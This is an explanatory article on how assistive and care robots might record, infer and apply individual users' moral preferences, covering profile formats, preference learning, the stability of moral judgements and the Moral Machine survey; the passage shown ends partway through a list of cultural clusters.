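# Modelling individual users' moral preferences for robot decisions, and transferring them between users

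## What does it mean for a robot to model its user's moral preferences?

An assistive robot helps a person, often an older or disabled one, with everyday life by fetching things, giving reminders and watching for falls. Some of its choices are moral ones, meaning that people object to them as wrong and not merely as inconvenient. A robot models its user's moral preferences when it keeps a record of which options that person tends to favour in such choices and consults the record before it acts. Researchers call the record a moral profile or an ethical profile. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to build moral considerations into machines, and departs from that field's older habit of fixing the rules at the design stage.

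Suppose a care robot reminds a woman each morning to take a pill, and one morning she refuses. The robot can respect her refusal and leave her alone, remind her once more later, or tell the nurse. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulate a similar case, which they call the Medication Dilemma and trace to Buchanan and Brock's work in medical ethics. In their version, the resident acknowledges the reminder but doesn't take the medicine, so the robot can't tell whether she decided not to or forgot. An open refusal removes that doubt, but her autonomy still conflicts with her health. Reminding her is not a stable compromise because, as Ramanayake and Nallur point out, a robot that only ever reminds her is in effect leaving her alone.

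Two sensible users could want different things here. One may think that whether she takes her medicine is her own business, and that a robot that reports on her makes her home like a hospital ward. Another, who was once hospitalised after skipping the same medicine, may want the robot to tell the nurse immediately and would feel let down if it only made a note. Even if they agree on the medical facts, a robot that follows one fixed rule will act against the wishes of one of them.

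### Which preferences are moral ones

Roboticists have long adapted machines to people's tastes, and moral preferences can seem like one more setting. *A Taxonomy of Preferences for Physically Assistive Robots* (Canal, Alenyà and Torras) divides the settings for robots that feed and dress people into two kinds. Configuration preferences govern how the robot carries out an action, including its speed, force, distance from the user and tone of voice. Decision-making preferences govern which action it takes, such as whether it announces each step or asks the user to shift position. Either kind can be global or specific to a task, and task-specific preferences override global ones. The paper's fictional user, an 80-year-old called Aunt Mery, likes a medium pace in general but wants the robot to feed her slowly in the morning.

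The taxonomy has no moral category because it defines a decision-making preference as a preference among actions that all lead to the final goal. Aunt Mery, for example, ends up with both shoes on whichever one she wants first. In the pill case, the three acts lead to different outcomes, and the two users differ over which outcome they want. The taxonomy therefore covers the voice in which the robot gives the reminder, but not whether it tells the nurse.

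Whether a preference is about comfort or morals depends on the user's reasons, which are hard for a robot to detect. A user who says "don't remind me again" may dislike the robot's voice, or she may resent being supervised. A softer voice will fix only the first problem.

A person's moral preferences also differ from what she judges to be right and from what she would actually do. The patient who refuses her pill may judge that nurses ought to know when patients skip medicine, prefer that her own nurse not get involved, and tell the nurse, if asked, that she took it. *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) criticises well-known value questionnaires for blurring some of these distinctions, because the values they offer, such as benevolence, already sound like things one should endorse. The paper favours asking people how they would act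 in a concrete situation, and why. It treats the answers as evidence of dispositions, which are tendencies that appear in the right circumstances but that other circumstances can block. For example, someone can be kind and still be short with everyone in an overloaded workplace.

That is a reasonable way to handle context, though it has drawbacks. A robot that copies what its user would do copies her lapses along with her convictions, and her answer to "what would you do?" may not match what she would actually do. Care adds a problem of its own, because the robot is the one acting and the user is the one affected. Someone might well report a friend's missed medicine but hate it if anyone reported hers.

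### Hard and soft ethics

Users get a say in only some of a robot's decisions, and robotics researchers have borrowed two terms from the philosopher Luciano Floridi to mark off which ones. In *Soft ethics, the governance of the digital*, Floridi (2018) describes hard ethics as coming before legislation and helping to shape it. Hard ethics can even require a person to break a bad law. Soft ethics applies after one has complied with the law and concerns what one ought to do beyond it.

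The robot papers use the terms "hard ethics" and "soft ethics" with a different meaning. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) defines hard ethics as laws and regulations and soft ethics as the user's ethical preferences. Its robot follows those preferences unless doing so would break the law. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes hard ethics as an envelope of permitted behaviour. A decent person could defend several courses of action within that envelope, and regulation alone doesn't determine which one to take.

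Donati and colleagues acknowledge that they have widened the term "soft ethics" to include the freedom to follow one's own priorities within the law, and not only what is morally good. Floridi's soft ethics is about what one ought to do, so a person can get it wrong. If soft ethics is instead whatever the user prefers, the robot can only go wrong by misreading the user. Donati and colleagues accept that such a system will therefore serve people with opposed values equally well, and compare it to a free press, which we value whatever the papers print.

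In their example of a care robot, keeping patients safe is hard ethics, and not forcing a patient to swallow a pill when that would injure her dignity is soft ethics. The example is questionable because in English law, for instance, treating a competent adult against her refusal is already unlawful, so not forcing her isn't a matter of personal preference. The law still leaves open what the robot does next, such as whether it reminds her again or tells the nurse. It leaves less open if the rules on confidentiality or the duty of care are strict, or if the user lacks the mental capacity to decide.

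### Weights and rewards

To act on preferences the robot needs them in a form it can calculate with. One common method starts from the morally relevant features of each outcome: whether the refusal stands, what happens to the user's health, who gets to know. Each feature receives a preference weight, a number saying how much this user cares about it. A reward function then gives every available act a score, and the robot takes the act with the highest one. In the simplest version the score is a weighted sum:

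$$R(a) = w_{\text{refusal}}\,f_{\text{refusal}}(a) + w_{\text{health}}\,f_{\text{health}}(a) + w_{\text{privacy}}\,f_{\text{privacy}}(a)$$

Here *a* is an act, each *f* measures how well the act does on one feature, and each *w* is the user's weight for that feature. Hard ethics removes unlawful acts before any scoring. Personalisation in this simple model consists only of using each user's own weights, so the robot can choose different acts for two users who agree on every *f*, that is, on what each act would bring about.

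A good deal of moral judgement goes into the *f* terms before anyone asks the user anything. In the simulation by Ramanayake and Nallur, telling the care worker straight away counts, as far as autonomy goes, the same as disobeying the resident. Merely logging the missed dose counts in autonomy's favour, on the assumption that she meant to miss it. Each further reminder counts against autonomy a little more than the one before. If she simply forgot, the assumption fails, and perfect knowledge of her weights won't rescue the score. (The adjustable values in their system also belong to the robot's "character", which a care provider would tune to suit a setting. This is a step short of modelling one resident.)

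The weights may change from one situation to another. The same woman could refuse a sleeping pill and a heart medicine on the same day and want the robot to treat the two refusals quite differently. Autili and colleagues conclude that designers should specify only how the system acquires preferences, revises them and detects conflicts between them, and leave the preferences themselves to be filled in while it runs.

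### One ruling value, or an order for each patient

Someone still has to decide which values go into the sum and whether any of them outranks the rest. Care robotics offers two quite different starting points. One comes from ACCOMPANY, a European Union project that ran from 2011 to 2014 and adapted a robot called Care-O-bot as a home companion for older people without cognitive impairment. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, set out six values for such a robot to promote:

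- autonomy, which is setting one's own goals and choosing the means to them;
- independence, or carrying out those goals without needing other people's permission, help or resources;
- enablement, having the means to realise one's choices;
- safety, being able to avoid pain or harm;
- privacy, pursuing one's goals unobserved;
- social connectedness, regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet.

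Autonomy is the organising value for every user. They argue that an older person is as much an adult as a middle-aged one, and we let middle-aged adults make their own mistakes. If someone would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let her turn off its prompts about the frame. The limit is grave harm. A robot should refuse to drop its user off a balcony, partly because it can't tell whether the request is a competent one. They suggest that sensors alert the user, not a remote carer, when she hasn't taken her tablets, and that she then be free to take them or not. In the pill case, this comes close to respecting the refusal.

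Values in Motion Design (VMD) is based on the view that each patient has her own values in her own order, that the order changes, and that designers therefore can't settle every trade-off beforehand. Designers keep control of intrinsic values, which are the ends of care, such as wellbeing and safety. For each patient, the robot ranks the extrinsic values that serve those ends, such as privacy and independence. It considers the top value first when it picks an action. It updates the ranking by asking the patient or her guardian, conferring with other carers, and checking its interpretation of what she wants. A ranking carries less information than weights do, since it shows that privacy outranks independence but not by how much. The robot's designers have described it to survey participants but have not built it.

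The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Neither lets the user decide when there is serious danger, and under both a user who says plainly what she wants will mostly get it. They differ when she hasn't said. An autonomy-first robot assumes she would want to be left in charge, whereas a VMD robot consults her list, which may rank something else first. The hospitalised user from earlier, who wants the nurse told, is better off with the list unless somebody asked her in advance.

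### What ACCOMPANY's panels said

The project sought the views of the people its framework was meant for. *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, by Draper, Sorell and colleagues, describes 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, with 123 participants: 55 older people, 30 informal carers and 38 professional carers. The groups discussed four fictional households. Marie has leg ulcers, ignores the robot's prompts to walk, and tells her nurse that she is moving more. Frank won't join an online fishing forum. Nina is rude, and her robot withholds help until she says please. Louis falls about once a week, doesn't want the robot alerting his daughters-in-law, and plays poker online.

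*A tentative proposal for an ethical framework* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) reports that participants mostly sided with the householder, provided that he or she had mental capacity. The main exception was when Louis fell. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should then summon help, whatever he had told it. The usual compromise was to give him time to get up first, and perhaps a choice of whom to call, but nobody specified how much time. Professional carers were less willing than the others to settle conflicts in the older person's favour. The Dutch groups valued politeness more than the other groups did, even towards a machine, and were more willing to let the robot try to improve Nina's manners.

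Participants found medicine reminders uncontroversial. They had little objection to health professionals seeing the robot's data for treatment, but objected more to relatives seeing it. Whether the robot should report a missed dose is answered largely by Draper and Sorell rather than the participants, by analogy with falls. They argue that staff shouldn't use the robot to check a patient's story without her consent, but that the robot should raise an alarm if missed doses reach a dangerous level, and the user shouldn't be able to switch that alarm off. In the pill case, then, a second reminder is acceptable, but whether the robot should tell the nurse depends on how dangerous it is to miss the pill.

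Participants who wanted to override a householder tended to describe the robot as a carer, arguing that a carer couldn't stand by while Louis lay on the floor. When they wanted to protect Nina from correction, they called it a servant or a mere appliance. Draper and Sorell noticed that people picked whichever role led to the conclusion they wanted. A profile built by asking users what the robot should do may therefore depend on what they took the robot to be at the time. Draper and Sorell also concede that designing the scenarios to set values against one another almost certainly biased the results.

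A later study, *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), found much the same pattern. All the stakeholder groups put a resident's autonomy ahead of care when the resident refuses a therapy session that the robot has reminded them about. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide." Safety again counted against autonomy, and at least one participant put safety first.

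After the panels, Draper and Sorell kept their six values but conceded that safety matters more than they had supposed. They concluded that generalised information about older users can't settle the conflicts, and that each user needs an individual agreement with whoever provides the robot. This brings the autonomy-first position considerably closer to VMD.

### How far the field has got

Calls for robots that follow each user's soft ethics are now common. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), a research roadmap, makes the same call for digital systems in general. Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025), in *RobEthiChor*, go further and have robots negotiate on the basis of their users' ethical preferences when these differ. There is much less evidence that such systems serve users well. Donati and colleagues offer a formal model. Reichert and colleagues ran their system in simulation,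 where it answered within 1.5 seconds and produced outcomes in line with the profiles it was given. This shows that the system works, but not whether the profiles describe any real person. Ramanayake and Nallur simulated both the resident and the robot, then asked ethicists to assess the robot's behaviour. The focus groups did involve real participants, but they discussed imaginary people. There are still few behavioural studies, in which researchers watch what people choose instead of asking them.

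## How can one person's moral attitudes be recorded for a robot to use?

The woman who refuses her pill may have firm views about what the robot should do next, but the robot can't use them until someone records them as data. The data format limits what she can tell the robot, however carefully anyone questions her. Researchers have proposed three main formats: ranked priorities, dispositions tied to situations, and numerical weights. They then have to fill in the format by asking her, watching her, or letting her correct the robot.

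### Ranked priorities

Reichert and colleagues define a profile as a set of dispositions, each with a rank that shows how much priority the user gives it in a particular context. In their example, a robot guides registered customers around a shopping mall. It is taking Alice and her small child to the bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to take him to the pharmacy. Both have given the robot ranks from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest, for six groups of people it might serve first:

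| Give precedence to | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| people with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| people in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| people with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| people with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot uses only the entries that apply to the people in front of it, and adds up their ranks. Alice has a child with her and is in a hurry, so on her own profile her request scores 4 + 3 = 7, against 2 for Bob's. On Bob's profile her request scores 5 + 3 = 8 and his scores 4. Both profiles favour Alice, and the robot carries on to the bathroom. (Where profiles conflict, the robot runs a negotiation between them.)

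Since each rank belongs to a context, Alice could have one order for the mall and another for a hospital. In the pill case, the woman could give "respect my refusal" a 5 for sleeping tablets and a 2 for her heart medicine. But she needs a list for every context, and somebody has to decide beforehand which contexts to tell apart.

The format cannot express an absolute priority. Reichert and colleagues intend this, since they treat ethical preferences as soft constraints, not vetoes. Alice gives her highest rank to people with health conditions, yet on her profile a healthy parent in a hurry scores 7 and goes ahead of someone who is ill, who scores 5. She may be content with that, but if she meant that illness always comes first, she cannot say so on a scale that stops at 5. Adding the ranks also treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, although nobody asked her whether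 she sees them as equal.

Ranks don't record reasons either. Alice and Bob both give urgency a 3, but she may think it's usually people's own fault that they're in a hurry, while he may never have thought about it.

### Dispositions tied to situations

Donati and colleagues record a situation, the options available in it and the option a person picks. They represent the situation as a list of true-or-false statements. They represent each option as four scores from 1 to 5, which rate its consequences for other people, its consequences for the person acting, its fit with social norms and its fit with personal experience.

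In one of their scenarios, ripe fruit is growing in a private park. The gate is open and nobody is around. Does the user go in and take one? The model turns her answer into a disposition in four steps:

1. The survey's designers describe the setting: private property, no one observing, a barrier that isn't in use, a desirable object. They score taking the fruit as (1, 4, 1, 3) and leaving it as (5, 2, 5, 4).
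2. The user answers that she would take one, and scores her reasons as (1, 5, 1, 5). The consequences for herself and her own experience weighed heavily with her, and other people and social norms hardly at all.
3. A program compares her scores with the designers' scores for the same act. It adds up the smaller number in each position and divides by the sum of the larger numbers, so that identical scores give 1:

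$$\frac{1+4+1+3}{1+5+1+5}=\frac{9}{12}=0.75$$

4. The threshold in this example is 0.7, so her answer counts as consistent. The program stores a disposition: in this setting, given a choice between (1, 4, 1, 3) and (5, 2, 5, 4), she picks (1, 4, 1, 3).

Because the entry contains scores rather than the word "fruit", software can apply it to cases that nobody has asked her about. If the park is public, Donati and colleagues score taking the fruit as (1, 4, 3, 3), since it is a milder breach of social norms. Little else changes, and the act has a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82, to the one she chose. A program that uses the nearest stored case would therefore predict that she would take the fruit, which seems right.

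Their other new case is less like the one in the park. A digital assistant is holding its user's place in an electronic queue and could swap it with that of a person in a wheelchair. Swapping scores (4, 4, 4, 5) and staying put scores (4, 4, 2, 2). Donati and colleagues suppose that the user has already made a similar choice in a similar setting, so the assistant swaps. But if the fruit answer were the only one on file and the program compared only scores, the assistant would keep the fruit picker's place, because staying put resembles taking the fruit (0.62) more than swapping does (0.53). Her liking for free fruit is poor evidence of how she treats disabled people in queues. The description of the setting should block such matches, but the model lets each application decide how close is close enough. If nothing fits, the program may also do nothing.

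Of the three formats, this one handles context best. Unlike a fixed score for each act, it can represent what decision theorists call menu effects, in which adding an option changes a person's choice between two others. For example, a user might prefer that the robot keep quiet rather than tell the nurse, but choose telling the nurse when telling the user's daughter is also an option.

The program uses the user's scores for her reasons only to decide whether to keep her answer. If it keeps the answer, it stores the designers' description of the act. A woman who takes the fruit because everyone in her village does might score her reasons as (1, 2, 5, 5). Their similarity to the designers' description is then 0.47, so the program discards her answer, although Donati and colleagues remark that many communities accept the practice. The same problem affects one of their own examples, in which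 a queue machine breaks down at a post office and the user can stay to help the clerk. The sample reasons for helping are (5, 2, 2, 5) and the sample description of helping is (5, 2, 4, 1). Their similarity is 0.63, which would fail at a threshold of 0.7. The model allows designers to lower the threshold or describe acts separately for each user, but lowering the threshold makes the reasons matter less.

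Absolute prohibitions are hard to record here too. One extra fact about a situation may reverse a choice, which is realistic, but a user who wants a rule with no exceptions has no way to specify that.

### Numerical weights

The weighted sum from the pill example needs a number for each feature, and few people could supply one if asked. Researchers therefore estimate the weights from choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons, to each person's answers:

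$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\sum_j \beta_j\,(a_j-b_j)$$

Here *P(A)* is the probability that the participant picks patient A, *a<sub>j</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* are the two patients' values on feature *j*, such as years of life gained, and *β<sub>j</sub>* is the participant's weight for that feature. The software finds the weights that make the participant's answers most likely. A total of 0 means the participant is equally likely to pick either patient, and a total of 2.2 means odds of about nine to one in favour of A.

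Weights can express trade-offs, such as how much privacy a user would give up for a given gain in health, but they reflect context only if it is included as a feature. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) included contextual features to predict judgements of blame. They collected judgements from 101 people on 300 scenarios, including one in which a farmer shoots a stranger who walks towards his barn at night. Their program learned weights for features such as whether there was an armed attacker. It matched the majority's verdict about 60% of the time, against about 30% for language models working alone. Because the researchers pooled the answers, the weights don't describe any one participant. An individual version would need far more answers from each person.

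A weighted sum also assumes that people decide by adding. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, objects that such models let only the weights differ between people. Some people may instead apply rules in order. For example, they might give the kidney to the patient with more dependents and break ties by alcohol use, then crime, then years of life. Weights can imitate this when each feature has few possible values. If each of the four features has three evenly spaced levels, weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 reproduce the ordered rule exactly, because the largest possible difference on the three lower features is 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26, which is less than the 27 for one step on the top feature.

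A very large weight can work like a prohibition, but only until the robot meets an outcome with more at stake than the designer allowed for. If a user never wants her son to know about her health, it would be safer for the robot to rule out any option that would tell him before it scores the rest, as it does with unlawful acts. Weights also show which considerations influenced a person's choice, but not why.

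### Asking the user

Questionnaires are the obvious way to fill in a profile, though designers disagree about what to ask. The Exosoul project, based at the University of L'Aquila, aims to build software that deals with digital systems on a user's behalf, following her moral preferences. Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) first tried to profile users by general traits, including idealism, relativism, conscientiousness and Machiavellianism. Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, abandoned that approach because it predicted poorly. They concluded that knowing someone is an idealist doesn't tell you what she will do in a particular situation.

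Donati and colleagues also decided against using several established morality questionnaires. Some divide morality into domains such as family, group and property, which leaves it unclear whether an answer about family applies to anything else. They rejected value surveys too, because these name values that people feel they ought to endorse.

The replacement has thirteen short scenarios. A user says whether she would, for example, stop to help the post-office clerk, give money to Wikipedia, or hand in a wallet containing €1,000 and no identification. After each yes or no, she rates from 1 to 5 how much four things influenced her choice: consequences for others, consequences for herself, personal experience and respect for the law. Donati and colleagues later widened "law" to "social norms". Of the 122 people who started the Italian version, 88 finished, taking 26 minutes on average.

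Alfieri and colleagues call the results encouraging, but the ratings don't separate people's reasons very well. In one scenario, the user learns of a lie that is damaging an acquaintance's reputation. Fourteen participants would not tell the acquaintance. The researchers attribute this to the consequences for the participants themselves, which received an average rating of 4.36, but personal experience averaged 4.43. In the fruit scenario, the 76 participants who would leave the fruit alone rated respect for the law at 4.04 and personal experience at 4.01. Alfieri and colleagues concede that personal experience scores highly almost everywhere and so gives little information. They plan to split it into the satisfaction a choice gives and the social image it creates. They have not yet shown that the new questionnaire predicts behaviour better than the one they dropped.

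### Watching the user

A robot could also learn from what its user does, and the main technique for this is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse version starts with a person's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would give it a high score.

The robot needs a list of situations, the acts available in each, and what each act tends to lead to. It records the person's choices. It then needs an assumption about how people get from rewards to choices. Early methods assumed that people choose well, and picked the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Many later ones assume noisy rationality, meaning that people usually pick the better act but sometimes slip:

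$$P(a)=\frac{e^{R(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{R(a')}}$$

With only two acts, this equation reduces to the kidney equation. If the woman skips her pill nine mornings out of ten, the robot infers that skipping it is worth 2.2 more to her than taking it.

Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, developed a margin-based method for finding long-term preferences across different tasks. They tested it on robot-assisted prehabilitation, in which patients exercise to prepare for treatment. The method learned to predict parts of the user's behaviour and stabilised after a few rounds. Prediction may be enough for planning an exercise session, but it isn't enough in the pill case, because a woman who keeps forgetting her pill and a woman who objects to it leave the same record.

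Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They represent a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns the rewards into behaviour, biases and lapses included. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, there is some planner that gets from one to the other. The proof is short: take a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces that behaviour. Here are two explanations of a refused pill:

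- Refusing is worth 1 to her and taking it 0, and she always does what is worth most to her.
- Refusing is worth −1 to her and taking it 0, and she always does what is worth least to her.

Both predict that she refuses, and so does the theory that nothing is worth anything to her and she refuses out of habit. Observing her for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what she will do in every situation. Whatever the robot does, its regret (the value she loses because it acted on the wrong preferences) could be at least half of the worst possible amount.

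Preferring simpler explanations would not help the robot reject the second one, absurd as it may seem, at least as Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity. Their measure is the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Reversing both the rewards and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, so a sensible account of a person and its exact opposite are about equally simple. The theories that she acts from blind habit and that she is perfectly rational in everything she does are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove, that the account a sensible observer would give is more complicated, because it has to specify which of her actions are lapses.

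This needn't stop anyone from building a robot. People infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that we can't have learned these from observation alone. A designer can give the robot some of them, such as that people rarely want the opposite of everything they do. Choosing between plausible explanations is harder. The woman may have forgotten, may be frightened of side effects, or may have thought it over and decided against the drug. Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, so if she forgets every morning, the robot will conclude that she doesn't want the drug. Asking her would help. Her answer is technically just more behaviour, but most of us would willingly build in the assumption that she means what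 she says.

### Letting the user correct the robot

A user can correct something the robot has done or is about to do, for example by telling it not to call the nurse. Her correction is in effect a comparison between the robot's act and the one she wanted. A designer could feed it into the equation for weights like any survey answer, or add it to Donati and colleagues' model as a new disposition. Unlike a survey answer, it comes from a real situation in which she has something to lose.

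Reichert and colleagues list feedback as one of three ways to obtain a profile. A user can also enter her ranks when she registers, or start with default values, perhaps drawn from data on her cultural group, that adapt over time. Alfieri and colleagues likewise regard their questionnaire as a first draft that will be continually updated through use. Neither group has tested how well such updating works. The robot may have to make a mistake before it learns, and it can't take back what it has told the nurse. Silence is also hard to interpret, since a user who doesn't object may approve or may not know what the robot did.

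### Do people give the same answer twice?

All these methods assume that a person has a settled attitude to record. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues gave online participants 60 decisions about who should receive a kidney in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the decisions in every session, changing the order of the patients and features so that people wouldn't recognise them. Three of the six were easy and three were meant to divide opinion.

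In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They almost never changed their answers on the easy decisions, but between 12 and 14% of answers on the divisive ones went against the same person's usual choice. Some people always gave the same answer on a given decision and a few split their answers evenly, but only five were perfectly consistent on all six.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. A pop-up asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Answers that broke a person's pattern also took longer than those that fitted it. The best predictor of inconsistency was a small gap between the two patients' total scores, calculated with the participant's own weights (the correlation between the gap and consistency was 0.43). This makes weights harder to estimate, because close calls are also the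 most informative questions. It is also a problem for care robots, which need a profile mainly for close calls.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73% or so for models of two different people. The comparison is a little unfair because each same-person model learned from one session's answers, while the different-person models learned from all sessions. Models fitted in the same way to a simulated participant that always followed fixed rules agreed only 89% of the time, so perhaps half of the apparent inconsistency comes from having too few answers. The participants also had no stake in the outcome and were mostly in the United States.

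Answers to other kinds of moral question are no more stable. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) had people judge sacrificial dilemmas twice. In these dilemmas, someone can save five people by doing something that causes the death of one. Nearly half of the ratings changed at least slightly, and in 14% of cases a person made a judgement on one occasion but not on the other. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first set of ratings perfectly predicted the second. Rehren found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that answers to two well-known morality questionnaires were about as stable as judgements about dilemmas. Value surveys are no more stable, since *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites an average correlation of 0.65 for Schwartz's.

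Some of these changes in answers may come from people working out what they think. Participants in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* changed their opinions during the study and said they had limited confidence in judgements made without more information. A robot should update a person's profile to reflect such changes, but average out those that are noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tries to separate the two by tracking how often each participant's answers change across sessions and how much their reliance on each feature shifts. Active learning, in which a program chooses each question based on earlier answers, may save effort, but *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that its usefulness depends on how much answers vary and whether the program's assumptions about the person are right.

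How researchers ask a question can also reverse the answer. *Moral preference reversals* describes six studies with 719 participants in all. People who rated acts one at a time thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When people saw both acts together, they judged the indirect killing worse. A robot designer therefore has to choose between asking "Should the robot tell the nurse?" and asking which is better, telling the nurse or leaving the user alone. The comparison looks more like the robot's task, but the user will experience one act at a time and will probably judge the robot that way.

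### Do answers predict conduct?

Even if someone answers a survey question the same way every time, the answer may not predict what they do. *Virtual Morality* notes that examples of people acting against their stated morals are easy to find, but that the general relation between moral judgement and action remains unclear. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, calls the evidence that answers to trolley-style dilemmas predict real moral behaviour "rather mixed". Part of the problem is poor measurement, because many studies compared one answer with one act. Single answers vary so much that we would expect these studies to find a weak link even if people generally do as they say.

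The dilemmas themselves may also be part of the problem. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* suggests two reasons why answers to strange scenarios might differ from everyday conduct. Either habits of thought that work well in ordinary life fail in an unusual setting, or the strangeness prompts people to think in ways they normally wouldn't. This is a reason to prefer everyday scenarios like Alfieri and colleagues' post offices and lost wallets. Those scenarios are still hypothetical, though, and people can say they would hand in €1,000 without giving up any money.

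Inferring a moral principle from an answer is even riskier. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises psychologists for routinely labelling people who choose to act in a dilemma as utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, and people who choose to do nothing as followers of moral rules. Someone may do nothing because she is frightened or can't decide, and a robot that recorded her as a rule-follower would carry that mistake into every later decision.

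A care robot most needs to predict whether its user will approve of what it does to her, but none of these studies measured users' approval. To measure it, researchers would have to record what users say in advance, let the robot act on those statements in the users' homes, and ask the users afterwards whether it did the right thing.

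## What do large surveys show about moral preferences across cultures?

Until a robot in a new home gets answers from its user about her moral preferences, it has to act on a prior, meaning the assumptions its designers gave it about her. They might take that prior from a survey of people in her country. The best-known candidate is the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

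### The dilemmas

Each dilemma shows two pictures, and the visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers. In one example, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. A program draws the 13 dilemmas in each session from about 26 million possibilities, which involve twenty characters, including a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal and a cat.

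The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Six of them describe the characters:

- species (humans or pets)
- number
- age
- sex
- physical fitness
- social status (executives or homeless people)

The other three attributes are whether the car stays on course or swerves, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The program varies these three at random throughout each session. A session includes two dilemmas about each of the six character attributes and one entirely random dilemma.

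The site opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. About 2.3 million people took part, and 492,921 of them also answered questions about themselves. Roughly 70% were men, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties.

### How to read the effects

Awad and colleagues summarise the answers with the average marginal component effect, which is how much one attribute changes a group's chance of being spared, averaged over the other attributes. For age it is

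$$\text{effect}_{\text{young}} = P(\text{spared}\mid\text{young}) - P(\text{spared}\mid\text{elderly})$$

Suppose visitors choose between saving children and saving elderly people in 200 dilemmas. In 100, the car has to swerve to save the children, and visitors save them 70 times. In the other 100, the car saves the children by staying on course, and visitors save them 80 times. The children survive in 150 of the 200 cases and the elderly people in 50, so the effect is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. A general reluctance to swerve can't explain this result, because saving either group required a swerve in half of the dilemmas.

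The same answers also show how much visitors dislike swerving. Visitors chose to stay on course in 110 of the 200 answers, which saved the children 80 times and the elderly people 30 times. They chose to swerve in the other 90, which saved the children 70 times and the elderly people 20 times. The effect of staying on course is therefore 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

In the real data the effect for age was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. The effect for staying on course was 0.06, so they chose that option only slightly more than half the time. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured people crossing legally, executives over homeless people, the fit over the overweight, and women over men, though less strongly. Among characters who appeared alone, they were most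 likely to spare a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman, and they spared a criminal less often than a dog.

The size of an effect depends partly on how the researchers built the dilemmas. In the age dilemmas, for example, younger characters always faced older ones. Awad and colleagues estimate that if the two sides had been alike on an attribute as often as they differed, the effects for species, age, sex, fitness and status would have been about half as large, while those for swerving, passengers and legal crossing would have been larger. The ranking of the nine attributes is therefore less certain than the direction of each preference.

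### Respondents' own characteristics

Awad and colleagues found that visitors' age, education, sex, income, politics and religion made little difference to their preferences. None of these changed any preference by as much as 0.1. Religion made the biggest difference, with people one standard deviation more religious than average being 0.09 more likely to spare humans over pets. Men were 0.06 less likely than women to spare female characters. No group reversed a preference, so men also favoured women, and conservatives and progressives both favoured the young.

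*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2025) used the same data as a baseline for testing language models. It combined all nine effects into one measure of the distance between opposite groups of respondents. The distances were greatest between older and younger people and between men and women, while political opponents gave similar answers.

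Both papers define "older" people as the oldest quarter of respondents, which starts at age 32 in this sample. Designers of care robots can therefore use the age comparison to learn how people over 31 differ from people under 22, but they can learn very little from it about people of 80.

### Three clusters of countries

To compare cultures, Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and calculated all nine effects for each. They put the effects on a common scale, by measuring how far each country was from the average in standard deviations. A clustering program then started with every country on its own and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. Near the top of the resulting tree were three cultural clusters:

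- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
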